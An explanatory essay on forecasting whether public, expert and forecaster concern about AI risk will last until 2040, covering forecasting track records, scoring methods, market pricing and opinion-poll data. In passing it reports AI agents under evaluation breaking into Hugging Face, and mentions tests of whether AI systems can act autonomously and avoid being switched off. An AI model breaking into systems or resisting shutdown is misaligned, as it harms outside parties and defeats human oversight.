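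| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

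By contrast, both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did on both climate technology and AI, so they were more accurate than experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

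Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual failed to beat the simple rules "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". The group medians were much more accurate, with weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule but none that they beat the trend rule.

A forecaster can do well over two or three years by assuming that things will stay as they are. But over 25 years, that assumption did much worse than people's own forecasts on Tetlock's questions about borders.

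FRI also looked for a link between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who feared a catastrophe were not clearly better or worse at forecasting the next three years than people who didn't. But with at most 169 participants, chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a weak link may exist. Even a strong link might not have shown whose long-run estimates were more accurate, since someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about what powerful AI would do.

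### The experts keep being surprised by AI

In 2025 FRI set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters about the future of AI. Its early results are consistent with the tournament's.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* appeared, OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, about five years early.

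The median expert was too cautious, but the percentages make the miss look larger than it was. A reader commented under the post that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solved and 14% meant about two. On a set that small, one lucky solution is worth almost seven percentage points. When FRI asked the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two more.

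Some individual forecasts can also be good even when the median is poor. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. FRI hopes to identify the panelists who get such questions right and see what else they believe, though the tournament gives little reason to expect that they will agree about the long-run risk.

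In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the panel's new answers to a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. The question came from the panel's first survey and was the first to be repeated. A revised forecast shows that people have changed their minds, but its accuracy will remain unknown until 2040.

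If forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, they may also underestimate how worried people will be about AI in 2040. More capable systems could frighten people sooner, so a Metaculus crowd that expects slow progress might put the chance of a yes too low. But faster progress might also bring better safety methods or get people used to powerful machines earlier, in which case the crowd's estimate might be too high. To correct the 85% for this bias, a forecaster would need to know how concern responds to capability, and none of these records measures that.

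### What carries over to opinion and policy

None of the scored forecasts described so far in this section was about attitudes. The nearest thing to a scored record on policy is from Tetlock's original project, which led to the long-range study. Its questions included whether a legislature's majority party would still have its majority two elections later, and whether a country's defence spending would rise or fall as a share of its budget over ten years. Most of the "long-term" forecasts he scored for his 2005 book had horizons of three to five years. Tetlock and colleagues recall that experts in that project had trouble beating base rates on changes of policy or leader.

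Scored forecasts of opinion polls or new laws two or more years ahead are hard to find. People have made such forecasts about AI, on Manifold for example, but most are too recent to score. Forecasts of AI's salience one year ahead can already be scored, though a year is a short time for an opinion to fade.

Two small tests are due in 2030. One is a tournament question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would again suggest that people had underestimated AI. Because the answer depends on Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology, a no could mean either that AGI hadn't arrived or that he wasn't convinced it had.

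LEAP's question is a purer forecast of opinion. The panel predicted what share of its own members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had best matched a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% probability that rapid progress would happen, and corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two can be very different. If every panelist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would put the chance of a "rapid" majority at zero. Once the answer is known, this will be one of the few scored forecasts of expert opinion over about five years, although the judges and the forecasters will largely be the same people.

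Until then, anyone who relies on the older records has to judge which of them is the best guide to forecasts of opinion. Tetlock and his co-authors think nuclear specialists may have had an advantage because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of border changes are less clear. Public and expert alarm is surely more like border changes in this respect. If so, specialists in AI or in public opinion deserve little extra trust over 14 years, and even a good crowd of forecasters may beat the base rate only modestly.

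The disputed borders and possible secessions in the study changed at an average rate of about 1% a year over 25 years. If the 2040 question requires an unbroken run, the 85% implies a similar yearly chance of lapsing, 1.1%, which would mean Metaculus forecasters expect their community's opinion of AI to be about as stable as those borders.

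## Scoring a 2040 forecast before 2040

Evaluators can catch some bad forecasts for 2040 before the outcome is known by checking them against a substitute that is available sooner: other people's forecasts, earlier events, the forecaster's own answers to related questions, or a market price. A substitute is useful only if it is closely tied to what will happen in 2040.

### Paying people to predict each other

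In reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method for questions that won't be answered for decades and for those that never will be, such as how many people would have died under a different policy.

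Their example shows why anyone would bother to do the research. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They could win by all answering zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, only 500 million can win. The method depends on both conditions.

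Karger and colleagues tested it in June 2021 with ten questions, on topics including oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases, whose answers would be known in less than four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew its prizes would be awarded at random. Seventeen superforecasters also took part. The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's average is zero and lower is better.

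| Prize based on | People | Error of best guess | Error over the whole range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The panel's forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the panel did about as well on the first measure as people who tried to match reality, and slightly worse on the second, but both did better than the control group. This is encouraging, but the superforecasters in the study were competing on outcomes, so the panel had a reason to be right that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas on a 2040 question the forecasters and the panel would be guessing about each other.

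Even with such a panel, predicting what better forecasters will say can be as hard as predicting the event itself. The superforecasters' median forecast for new Covid cases in India on 30 June was about 75,000. The people paid to match them said 122,000, which was further from that median than the control group's 117,000.

Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both groups share. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters estimated American Covid deaths with and without various policies. Although the teams had no contact, their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 were very similar (correlation 0.83). But their pooled median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, while the reported figure was just under 379,000, near their 75th percentile. Anyone who had forecast 379,000 while the other team stood near 280,000 would have lost money despite being right.

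The mathematical model in the paper assumes this problem away, because each forecaster receives information that is noisy but on average correct. Forecasters in the model care about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and their best answer is the weighted average

(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others)/(α + π).

If the information is unbiased, what forecasters believe matches what they expect others to say, and they do best by answering honestly. But someone who believes the right figure is 60%, expects the others to say 85%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth should answer 80%. After the Covid tournament, seven of the 19 people who completed a survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they said the difference averaged only 15%.

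The 2040 Metaculus question is similar, since forecasts will presumably settle it too. Its answer depends only on what Metaculus users think in 2040, so today's forecasters can share a mistake about AI itself without harm, but not a mistake about how opinion will change. If two teams both assumed that AI would stay in the news, they could settle on 85% and receive full payment when the right figure was 60%.

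Skill at predicting other forecasters is also hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk from every source. They may have had better judgement generally, or they may just have held views close to everyone else's. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend reciprocal scoring for such risks but acknowledge that the gains may be limited to horizons of one to five years.

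### Events that come sooner

Forecasters can also look for earlier events that would change their 2040 forecasts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for finding such events and tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability of extinction. They then named events at successive dates, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially change this probability, and gave the new probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what probability of extinction they would give if it happened and if it didn't.

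These estimates give each question a value of information, which measures how much its answer should change a forecaster's mind on average. The average matters because a dramatic event is of little use as a test if it will almost certainly not happen. Suppose a forecaster gives the 2040 claim 85%, and expects a Brier score of 0.1275. They think there is a 90% chance that the judgement will still hold in 2030. If it does, they will go to 90%, and if it doesn't, to 40%. Learning the answer cuts their expected Brier score to 0.105, a reduction of about 18%. They also think there is a 1% chance of a worldwide ban on advanced AI by 2030, which would take them all the way down to 10%. Learning whether the ban has happened reduces the expected score by only about 4%. (McCaslin and colleagues use a different formula, but the logic is the same.)

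On average, the interview questions due in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This ratio makes the interview questions look better than they are, because the platform questions were nearly useless for this purpose. The best platform question removed 0.28% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 3.55% for the best interview question due in 2030, which asked whether AI systems would do something on the scale of freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. Only eight people supplied these ratings, and they made some of them in a minute or less.

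The weak point is the link between the early event and the late one. Someone can give excellent probabilities for events up to 2030 and still be wrong about what those events imply for 2040, and their 2030 score won't show the error. People may also not change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

### Why good tests may settle little

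For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find early events that would narrow their disagreement. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030. The median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, fell from 25% to 20% among the worried and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

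One of the best questions concerned tests by the organisation ARC Evals (now METR) of whether AI systems can operate on their own and avoid being switched off. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptical one from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Several questions together might narrow it more, but most of the disagreement didn't depend on anything the participants expected to see by 2030.

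The 2040 claim should be easier to test this way, because 2030 is much closer to 2040 than to 2100, and an opinion in 2030 is the same kind of thing as an opinion in 2040. Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks the more likely reason is that such a change would suggest new evidence, though people may also follow their friends.

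Rising public concern is an early sign whose meaning depends on the claim being scored. If concern rises by 2030, a yes in 2040 becomes more likely for a claim about voters or laws. It could become less likely for a claim about forecasters' probabilities, if more forecasters react as three of the worried participants did. Those three were among six who lowered their estimates during the project, and they cited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

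### Do the dates fit together?

In a consistency check, the organiser asks one person for several related probabilities and tests whether they can all be right. This requires neither a second group nor an early event, so it can expose an error in a 2040 forecast today.

Which rule applies depends on how the question treats time. The probability that something will happen at least once by a given date can only stay level or rise as the date moves later. The probability that a state will continue without a break can only stay level or fall. Suppose someone gives these chances that Gallup will find at least 5% of Americans naming AI as the top problem in some poll:

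- by the end of 2030: 40%
- by the end of 2035: 35%
- by the end of 2040: 50%

The first two can't both be right, since a poll in 2029 that put AI at 5% would count for 2035 as well. Someone could exploit the mistake by selling this person a $100 ticket on 2030 for $40 and buying one on 2035 from them for $35. If AI reaches 5% by 2030, the two $100 payouts cancel out. If it does so between 2031 and 2035, the exploiter collects another $100. In every case, the exploiter keeps at least $5.

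For a state that can lapse and return, errors are harder to spot. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance that Metaculus will judge AI risk significant at the start of 2030, 60% for 2035 and 85% for 2040 might have a coherent story about a temporary loss of interest. But suppose they add that a judgement absent in 2035 would have only a 10% chance of being back by 2040. Even if every judgement present in 2035 survived, the probability for 2040 could be no higher than

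0.60 × 100% + 0.40 × 10% = 64%.

So at least one of their numbers has to change, but the check can't show which. They could raise the 60%, raise the 10% or cut the 85%.

Passing these checks is weak evidence of accuracy. A person who puts the chances of an unbroken run to those three dates at 99%, 98% and 97% is consistent but may be badly overconfident. The checks are also less reliable for crowds than for individuals. If different people answer the 2030 and 2035 questions, the two medians can conflict without anyone making a mistake.

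### What a price for 2040 means

A prediction market's daily price may be a poor running score for a 2040 forecast. The price works as a score for next month's election because a trader who sees an error can profit by correcting it, but with a wait of 14 years, the correction may cost more than it earns.

Suppose a market sells one "yes" and one "no" for a total of $1, and whoever is right receives the dollar in 2040. A trader could instead earn 4% a year on safe bonds, so the 2040 dollar is worth 1/1.04^14 today, or about 58 cents. A trader who is 85% sure of a yes should pay at most 0.85 × 58, or 49 cents. The same trader values a "no" at 0.15 × 58, or about 9 cents, so they will buy one only if the price of a "yes" is at least 91 cents. If everyone agrees on 85%, any price between 49 and 91 cents can persist, because nobody gains by moving it.

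This gap narrows if the winner receives the interest on the deposited dollar. The table shows the range of prices that nobody would correct if all traders believed the probability was 85% and held their bets to the end.

| Yearly return elsewhere | Yearly interest for the winner | Prices nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 49 to 91 cents |
| 4% | 3% | 74 to 87 cents |
| 4% | 4% | 85 cents only |
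| 20% | none | 7 to 99 cents |

The last row could describe a play-money market. Traders can't put play money into bonds, but they can bet it on questions that resolve next week, and a good trader may earn far more than 4% a year that way. Play money can therefore make the distortion worse, though traders who care little about their balance may bet on 2040 anyway, for fun or to express a view.

Most traders don't have to wait until the market resolves, because they can sell to someone else. But a trader who plans to sell in 2028 is betting on what other traders will think in 2028, so the market shares the main weakness of reciprocal scoring. The price can rise for years because traders expect it to keep rising.

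Metaculus avoids the discounting problem because its users don't tie up any money. Someone who values points in 2040 only 58% as much as points today still maximizes their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. However, the long wait gives them less reason to think hard about the question.

### Questions to ask now

For the 2040 claim, the most useful of these methods is probably a set of questions about the same judges that can be resolved before 2040. For each question, forecasters should record the probability of a yes, the probability they would give the 2040 claim after a yes, and the probability they would give it after a no. The last two, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average out to their current probability for the 2040 claim. The thresholds below are illustrative and follow the versions of the claim given earlier for each judge.

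- **The public.** In Gallup's polls for 2030, will an average of at least 3% of US adults name AI or technology, unprompted, as the country's most important problem? In the last national poll of 2030 that asks, will at least half say they are very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race?
- **AI researchers.** In a survey in 2032 of the best-paid and most cited researchers, will at least half of those whose work relates to AGI pass a short test on the main safety concerns? If they don't, the majority that Shah described can't yet exist, whatever the others think.
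- **Forecasters.** On 1 January 2030, will the Metaculus community prediction give at least 5% to AI causing a global catastrophe before 2100? Among people who forecast on that question in both 2027 and 2030, will the median have fallen by more than half? The second question separates changes of mind from changes of membership.
- **Governments.** At the end of 2030, will at least three G20 countries have a law in force that obliges developers to test whether their AI systems could cause mass deaths, and to withhold those that fail? By the end of 2033, will any country have repealed or suspended such a law?

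## How often and how fast public concern changes

Public opinion on most subjects changes slowly, but a subject's salience, the share of people who bring it up unprompted, can double or halve within months. A forecast about the public in 2040 therefore needs separate base rates for concern and salience.

### A thousand repeated questions

The standard evidence on how often opinion changes is Page and Shapiro's *The Rational Public* (1992), which traced Americans' policy preferences from the 1930s to 1990 using 1,128 questions that pollsters had asked in identical words at least twice. They counted a change only if the share giving an answer moved by at least six percentage points, roughly enough to rule out sampling error.

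*Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) reported that opinion never moved that far on 58% of the questions. The other questions produced 556 changes, since some changed more than once. Of these changes, 44% were smaller than ten points. Only 13% were 20 points or more, and those usually took many years. Reversals were rare too. Of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal fluctuations, only 18% moved significantly in opposite directions within two years or changed at least three times within four.

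According to a reader's summary of *The Rational Public* (2010), 41% of the changes were nevertheless abrupt, meaning that opinion moved at a rate of at least ten points a year. An abrupt change can still be small, since seven points in six months would qualify. Abrupt changes were more common in foreign policy, where circumstances change quickly, but the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 also changed American opinion on nuclear power abruptly.

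These results support forecasting that a large majority will last. About 72 of the 556 changes (13%) were of 20 points or more, so at most 6% of the questions had a change that large, and some of those changes were increases. If 75% of the public holds a view and the threshold is 50%, only a very large fall will make the answer no, whereas an ordinary fall of six or seven points is enough if 53% hold it.

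The 58% is not a yearly rate, because the gaps between polls ranged from weeks to years. Page and Shapiro also studied 80 policy questions that pollsters repeated within weeks or months. After adjusting for news coverage, they found that the first result predicted the second with a coefficient of 0.97. A policy whose support was 30 points above average in the first poll would have been about 29 points above average in the second. If opinion shrank towards the average by this much every three months, only 0.97^56, or 18%, of the original lead would remain after 14 years (56 quarters), and the 30 points would have become about five. This is only an illustration, and the true decay is probably much slower, since sampling error alone can pull such a coefficient below 1. Even so, small changes each quarter can add up to a large change over 14 years.

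In *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, Barabas objected that the six-point rule makes opinion look too stable. In a poll of more than 2,000 people who are evenly split, a change of four or five points can be statistically significant, and when 90% are on one side, two points can be enough. Many of the cases that Page and Shapiro had classified as stable turned out to be changes under more exact tests. This matters less to someone forecasting whether opinion will stay above a threshold, because a fall from 90% to 87%, even if real, leaves opinion well above a threshold of 50%.

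Other studies also found more stability than change. The sociologist James Davis reviewed 160 items that the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, had repeated between 1972 and 1977. About a quarter had clearly changed, another quarter might have, and about half had stayed constant or moved too little for samples of 1,500 people to detect. *The Rational Public? A Canadian Test of the Page and Shapiro Argument* found Canadian opinion about as stable as American opinion between 1941 and 2001. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* found that most opinions changed little in the countries it covered.

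Public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, through cohort replacement, in which young people with different views replace older people who die. In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout followed 283 survey items from 1972 to 2018 and found that each generation was, on balance, more liberal than the one before. Following Davis, Hout called differences between generations the climate and changes within them the weather.

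Generational replacement can't change public opinion much by 2040. Over those 14 years, young people reaching adulthood will replace roughly a fifth to a quarter of American adults. Even if they are 20 points more worried about AI than the people they replace, overall concern will rise by only four or five points. Any larger change would have to come mainly from people changing their minds.

### Why attention fades

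The economist Anthony Downs described how the public loses interest in a problem in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. Experts or campaigners are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed the problem.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, in money or in habits they would have to give up.
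4. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, while a newer problem enters its second stage.
5. The problem gets occasional bursts of attention, usually more than it got before the cycle began, and the agencies and laws created in the second stage carry on working.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people didn't suffer from it directly, if its causes also benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it wasn't exciting enough to hold an audience. The risk of an AI catastrophe fits the first two conditions well, because nobody has yet suffered from such a catastrophe and hundreds of millions of people use AI products. It fits the third less well, because stories about machines escaping human control have entertained audiences for a century.

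Answers to Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem can change sharply within months. In Gallup (2026), mentions of immigration rose from 10% in January to 20% in February, then fell to 8% by May. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April, then fell to 3% in July. About 45% of Americans named the coronavirus in April 2020, but mentions of diseases of all kinds stayed below 0.5% in every poll from January to July 2026.

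Most of these swings are weak evidence for Downs's theory. The theory predicts that people lose interest while the problem remains, but deaths from the coronavirus fell enormously after 2020. Climate change is a better test because it remains unsolved. From April to September 2026, only 1% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change in each of Gallup's monthly polls. But this low figure doesn't establish that the public went through all five stages, or that boredom was the cause, since other problems may have seemed more urgent.

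Attention to AI might last longer if people experience its drawbacks themselves. Data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and land, already have local opponents. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, predicted that this opposition would sway some American elections in 2026. The investors later graded the prediction partly right, because critics of data centres had won primaries but the November elections had not yet taken place. However, voters who object to a data centre may not fear an AI catastrophe, so this opposition could draw more attention to AI without making people more worried about the risk in the Metaculus question.

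### The thermostat

Public demand for action can also fall because governments act. Wlezien proposed in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) that people compare the policy they want with the policy they have. In its simplest form,

R = P* − P,

where P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it gets, and R is how much more it wants. When a government moves P closer to P*, demand for more falls, much as a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm enough.

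Suppose voters want AI safety rules with a strictness of 7 out of 10 and the current rules are at 3. The gap is 4, and polls find a large majority for stricter rules. A new law then raises the strictness to 6. The gap falls to 1 and the majority shrinks or disappears, although voters are as worried about AI as before. A forecast that most people will still want "more regulation" in 2040 could therefore fail because stricter rules had already passed. Answers to a question about how dangerous AI is should change less, but they may also change if the law reassures people.

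Wlezien's clearest evidence is that when American defence spending rose, support for further increases fell. Page and Shapiro found a similar effect in questions about whether taxes are too high, where the wording stays the same but the tax rate changes. Page and Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) found that American policy has tended to follow large, stable changes of opinion on salient issues, so the feedback could matter for AI if concern about it becomes widespread and lasting.

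Abortion is a less certain case of thermostatic opinion. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* found only small differences between generations but larger swings over time. American opinion became more conservative during Ronald Reagan's presidency in the 1980s, then more liberal for much of the 1990s, which may have been a thermostatic response to Reagan-era rhetoric and to Supreme Court decisions. It turned sharply conservative around the early 2000s and then drifted back. Support for legal abortion peaked in 2022, the year the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it. That timing fits a thermostatic response, but the drift had begun long before the decision.

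The thermostatic model also assumes that people notice what the government has done. Most voters know roughly whether their country is at war, but few could say whether it requires AI developers to test their models. An obscure law might make AI safer without reducing demand for action, while a well-publicised but useless one could reduce demand without making AI safer. The Canadian study raises a further difficulty. Governments in Canada act ahead of public opinion more often than American ones do, so stable opinion may partly reflect what the government has already done.

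### High levels ten and fourteen years later

To forecast whether public concern will persist, we need to know how often a high level of concern is still high after 10 to 15 years. Gallup's monthly polls provide one example for salience. In 70 polls between 2008 and 2014, at least half of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important. Ten years after each of these polls, the figure was below 50%. However, all 70 polls followed the same financial crisis, so they are closer to one independent case than to 70.

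Gallup also asks Americans to rate economic conditions as excellent, good, only fair or poor. The question measures dissatisfaction rather than fear of a future disaster, but its wording is constant and the series is long enough for the calculation. The table lists every April poll from 2005 to 2012 in which at least 40% answered "poor", with the figures from ten and fourteen years later.

| April poll | "Poor" | Ten years later | Fourteen years later |
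|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 46% | 13% | 42% |
| 2009 | 61% | 14% | 47% |
| 2010 | 46% | 39% | 44% |
| 2011 | 50% | 26% | 39% |
| 2012 | 40% | 42% | 47% |

With a threshold of 40%, the level was still high or high again in one case out of five after ten years and in four out of five after fourteen. (Gallup polled twice in April 2020. The table uses the first result, and using the second, 43%, would make the ten-year rate two out of five.) People became less gloomy in the late 2010s, then gloomy again after the pandemic began and prices rose. A 2009 forecast that at least 40% would answer "poor" in April 2023 would have been right, but a forecast that the figure would never drop below 40% in between would have failed within a few years.

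Worry about climate change has varied in much the same way. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said they personally worried "a great deal" or "a fair amount" about global warming was 72% in 2000, 51% in 2004, 66% in 2008, 51% in 2011 and 66% in 2017. If the threshold for high concern is 60%, concern was high in 2000 but not in 2010, when the figure was 52%. It was high in both 2007 and 2017, although the share fell to about half in between. The physical danger didn't shrink and grow that quickly, so other things must have changed people's answers. Likely causes include the recession that began in late 2007, which gave people more immediate worries, and the growing disagreement between the two main parties.

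Opinion on nuclear power has been even less settled. In Gallup's polls, 62% of Americans favoured using it for electricity in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident in Japan. By 2016 only 44% did, and a majority was opposed for the first time in the series. Support had recovered to 61% by 2025, so the opposing majority lasted less than nine years. People's answers reflect their views on energy prices and climate change as well as their fear of accidents, so the recovery does not necessarily mean that they came to consider reactors safe.

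Public opinion can also change and stay changed, as it did on same-sex marriage. Gallup found that 27% of Americans favoured legal recognition in 1996 and that a majority, 53%, did for the first time in 2011. Support has stayed near or above half since then, reaching 71% in 2022 and 2023 and standing at 68% in 2025. Someone who forecast in 2011 that at least half of Americans would still be in favour 14 years later would have been right by 18 percentage points. Page and Shapiro found that some of the largest changes in their data were slow rises in support for civil rights, which no single event could explain.

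Of these examples, worry about climate change is probably the most similar to worry about AI. Both concern a threat that is global, technical and largely in the future, and acting against either can be expensive for powerful companies. Support for same-sex marriage, by contrast, is a judgement about how to treat people, which a later accident or new measurement was unlikely to reverse. If AI resembles climate change, public concern about it is likely to lapse before 2040 and likely to recover later.

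These few cases don't provide a proper base rate, since researchers know about them partly because the trends in opinion were interesting. Nobody seems to have compiled a base rate from every question on which concern was high in a given year, such as 1995.

### Worry about AI

Polls on AI don't go back far enough to show what happens after ten years, but they do show one abrupt change. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and stayed near that level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A rise of 14 points in about a year is fast compared with the changes in Page and Shapiro's data.

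Between 2023 and 2024, one pollster found worry steady at about half the population, while Gallup found that the most negative view of AI became less common. Gallup began asking in 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share who saw more harm fell by nearly a quarter, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. Most of the people who left that group moved to the middle answer. The share who saw more good changed little, from 10% in 2023 to 13% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup*.

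Questions about losing control of AI are rarer and more sensitive to wording. In the Ipsos survey described earlier, the 60% who saw a real threat were asked about an "AI-based defense system" that threatens humanity by "breaking free of human control". The word "defense" probably makes people think of weapons, so the figure doesn't measure fear of AI in general. When YouGov asked more broadly about AI causing the end of the human race, a little under half of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in both 2023 and 2025.

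People may consider AI a real danger without naming it unprompted. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. In a 2023 YouGov poll that offered a list of threats, about 17% chose AI. The difference can't be due to lists raising every answer, because climate change scored lower on YouGov's list, at 38%. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unless someone mentions it, or may fear looking silly.

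When Rethink Priorities prompted people to think about extinction, nine in ten still named only causes other than AI. Gallup's respondents get no such prompt, so it is easier to understand why they rarely mention AI. People can still take the danger seriously without bringing it up. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median respondent gave AI about a 15% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%.

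An alarming incident in July 2026 was a small test of how public concern responds to news. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In Gallup's July poll, which finished interviewing the day before, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology as the most important problem. In August and September, 1% did.

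The 1% figure could reflect a small effect of the news or none. Gallup interviews about 1,200 people a month, so 1% is about 12 of them, and the figure had already reached 1% in April. An increase as large as the one for immigration between January and February would have been unmistakable. The incident may have raised concern without raising salience, but establishing that would require a poll that asked about concern directly, in the same words, before and after July.

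### Forecasts of AI's salience

A few forecasts about public attention to AI can already be checked. At the end of 2024, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) surveyed 421 people for *AI 2025 Forecasts* about how AI would develop in 2025. One question asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or technology as the most important problem by the end of that year. To reduce noise, the answer would be the average of Gallup's latest four months. A matching Manifold market used the same rule.

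The average had been 0.38% at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent expected it to reach 2%, but the result was 0.625%. The estimate for the same question in Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most* was 1.15%, which was closer but still nearly twice the result. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than either, with an error of about a quarter of a percentage point.

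The respondents were not typical of the public. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad consequences, and half expected such AI by 2030. Some who forecast a salience above 5% thought that job losses and safety fears would make AI a leading issue. They may have expected other people to start sharing their worries, but expecting fast AI progress didn't always lead to this mistake. Staff at the AI Futures Project, which is known for predicting very rapid progress, did particularly well on the salience question compared with other respondents.

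Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Of the 111 valid ranges for salience, 73% contained it, which suggests only slight overconfidence. The figure for the revenue of AI companies was 58%. But all 111 salience ranges refer to one outcome, so the 73% is weak evidence of calibration.

The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third overall in the survey and described her own salience forecast as somewhat too high. For December 2026, she gave a median of 2%, with a 20% chance of a figure below about 1% and a 20% chance of one above 7%. Gallup's figure for December 2025 was 1%. Her range extends much further above the median than below it, which makes sense because the figure is close to zero and can jump after a single event. She would have preferred to forecast AI's typical rank among issues but knew of no regular poll that measured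 it.

As of September 2026, the figure still had to double, to 2%, to reach Cotra's median forecast. The July poll had a margin of error of four points for a result near 50%, which implies a typical error of about 0.4 points when the true share is 1%. If the true share were 1%, roughly one poll in ten would show 2% or more by chance. A December result of 2% would be a success for Cotra's median but would not by itself show that anyone had become more concerned.

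The Metaculus forecast for January 2028 fell from 19.3% in August 2025 to 11.7% in mid-2026, but it still implies a much larger rise. An increase to 11.7% in the 16 months from September 2026 is possible, since mentions of war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% to 8% in two months. But it took a war to cause that rise, and mentions had fallen by more than half three months later.

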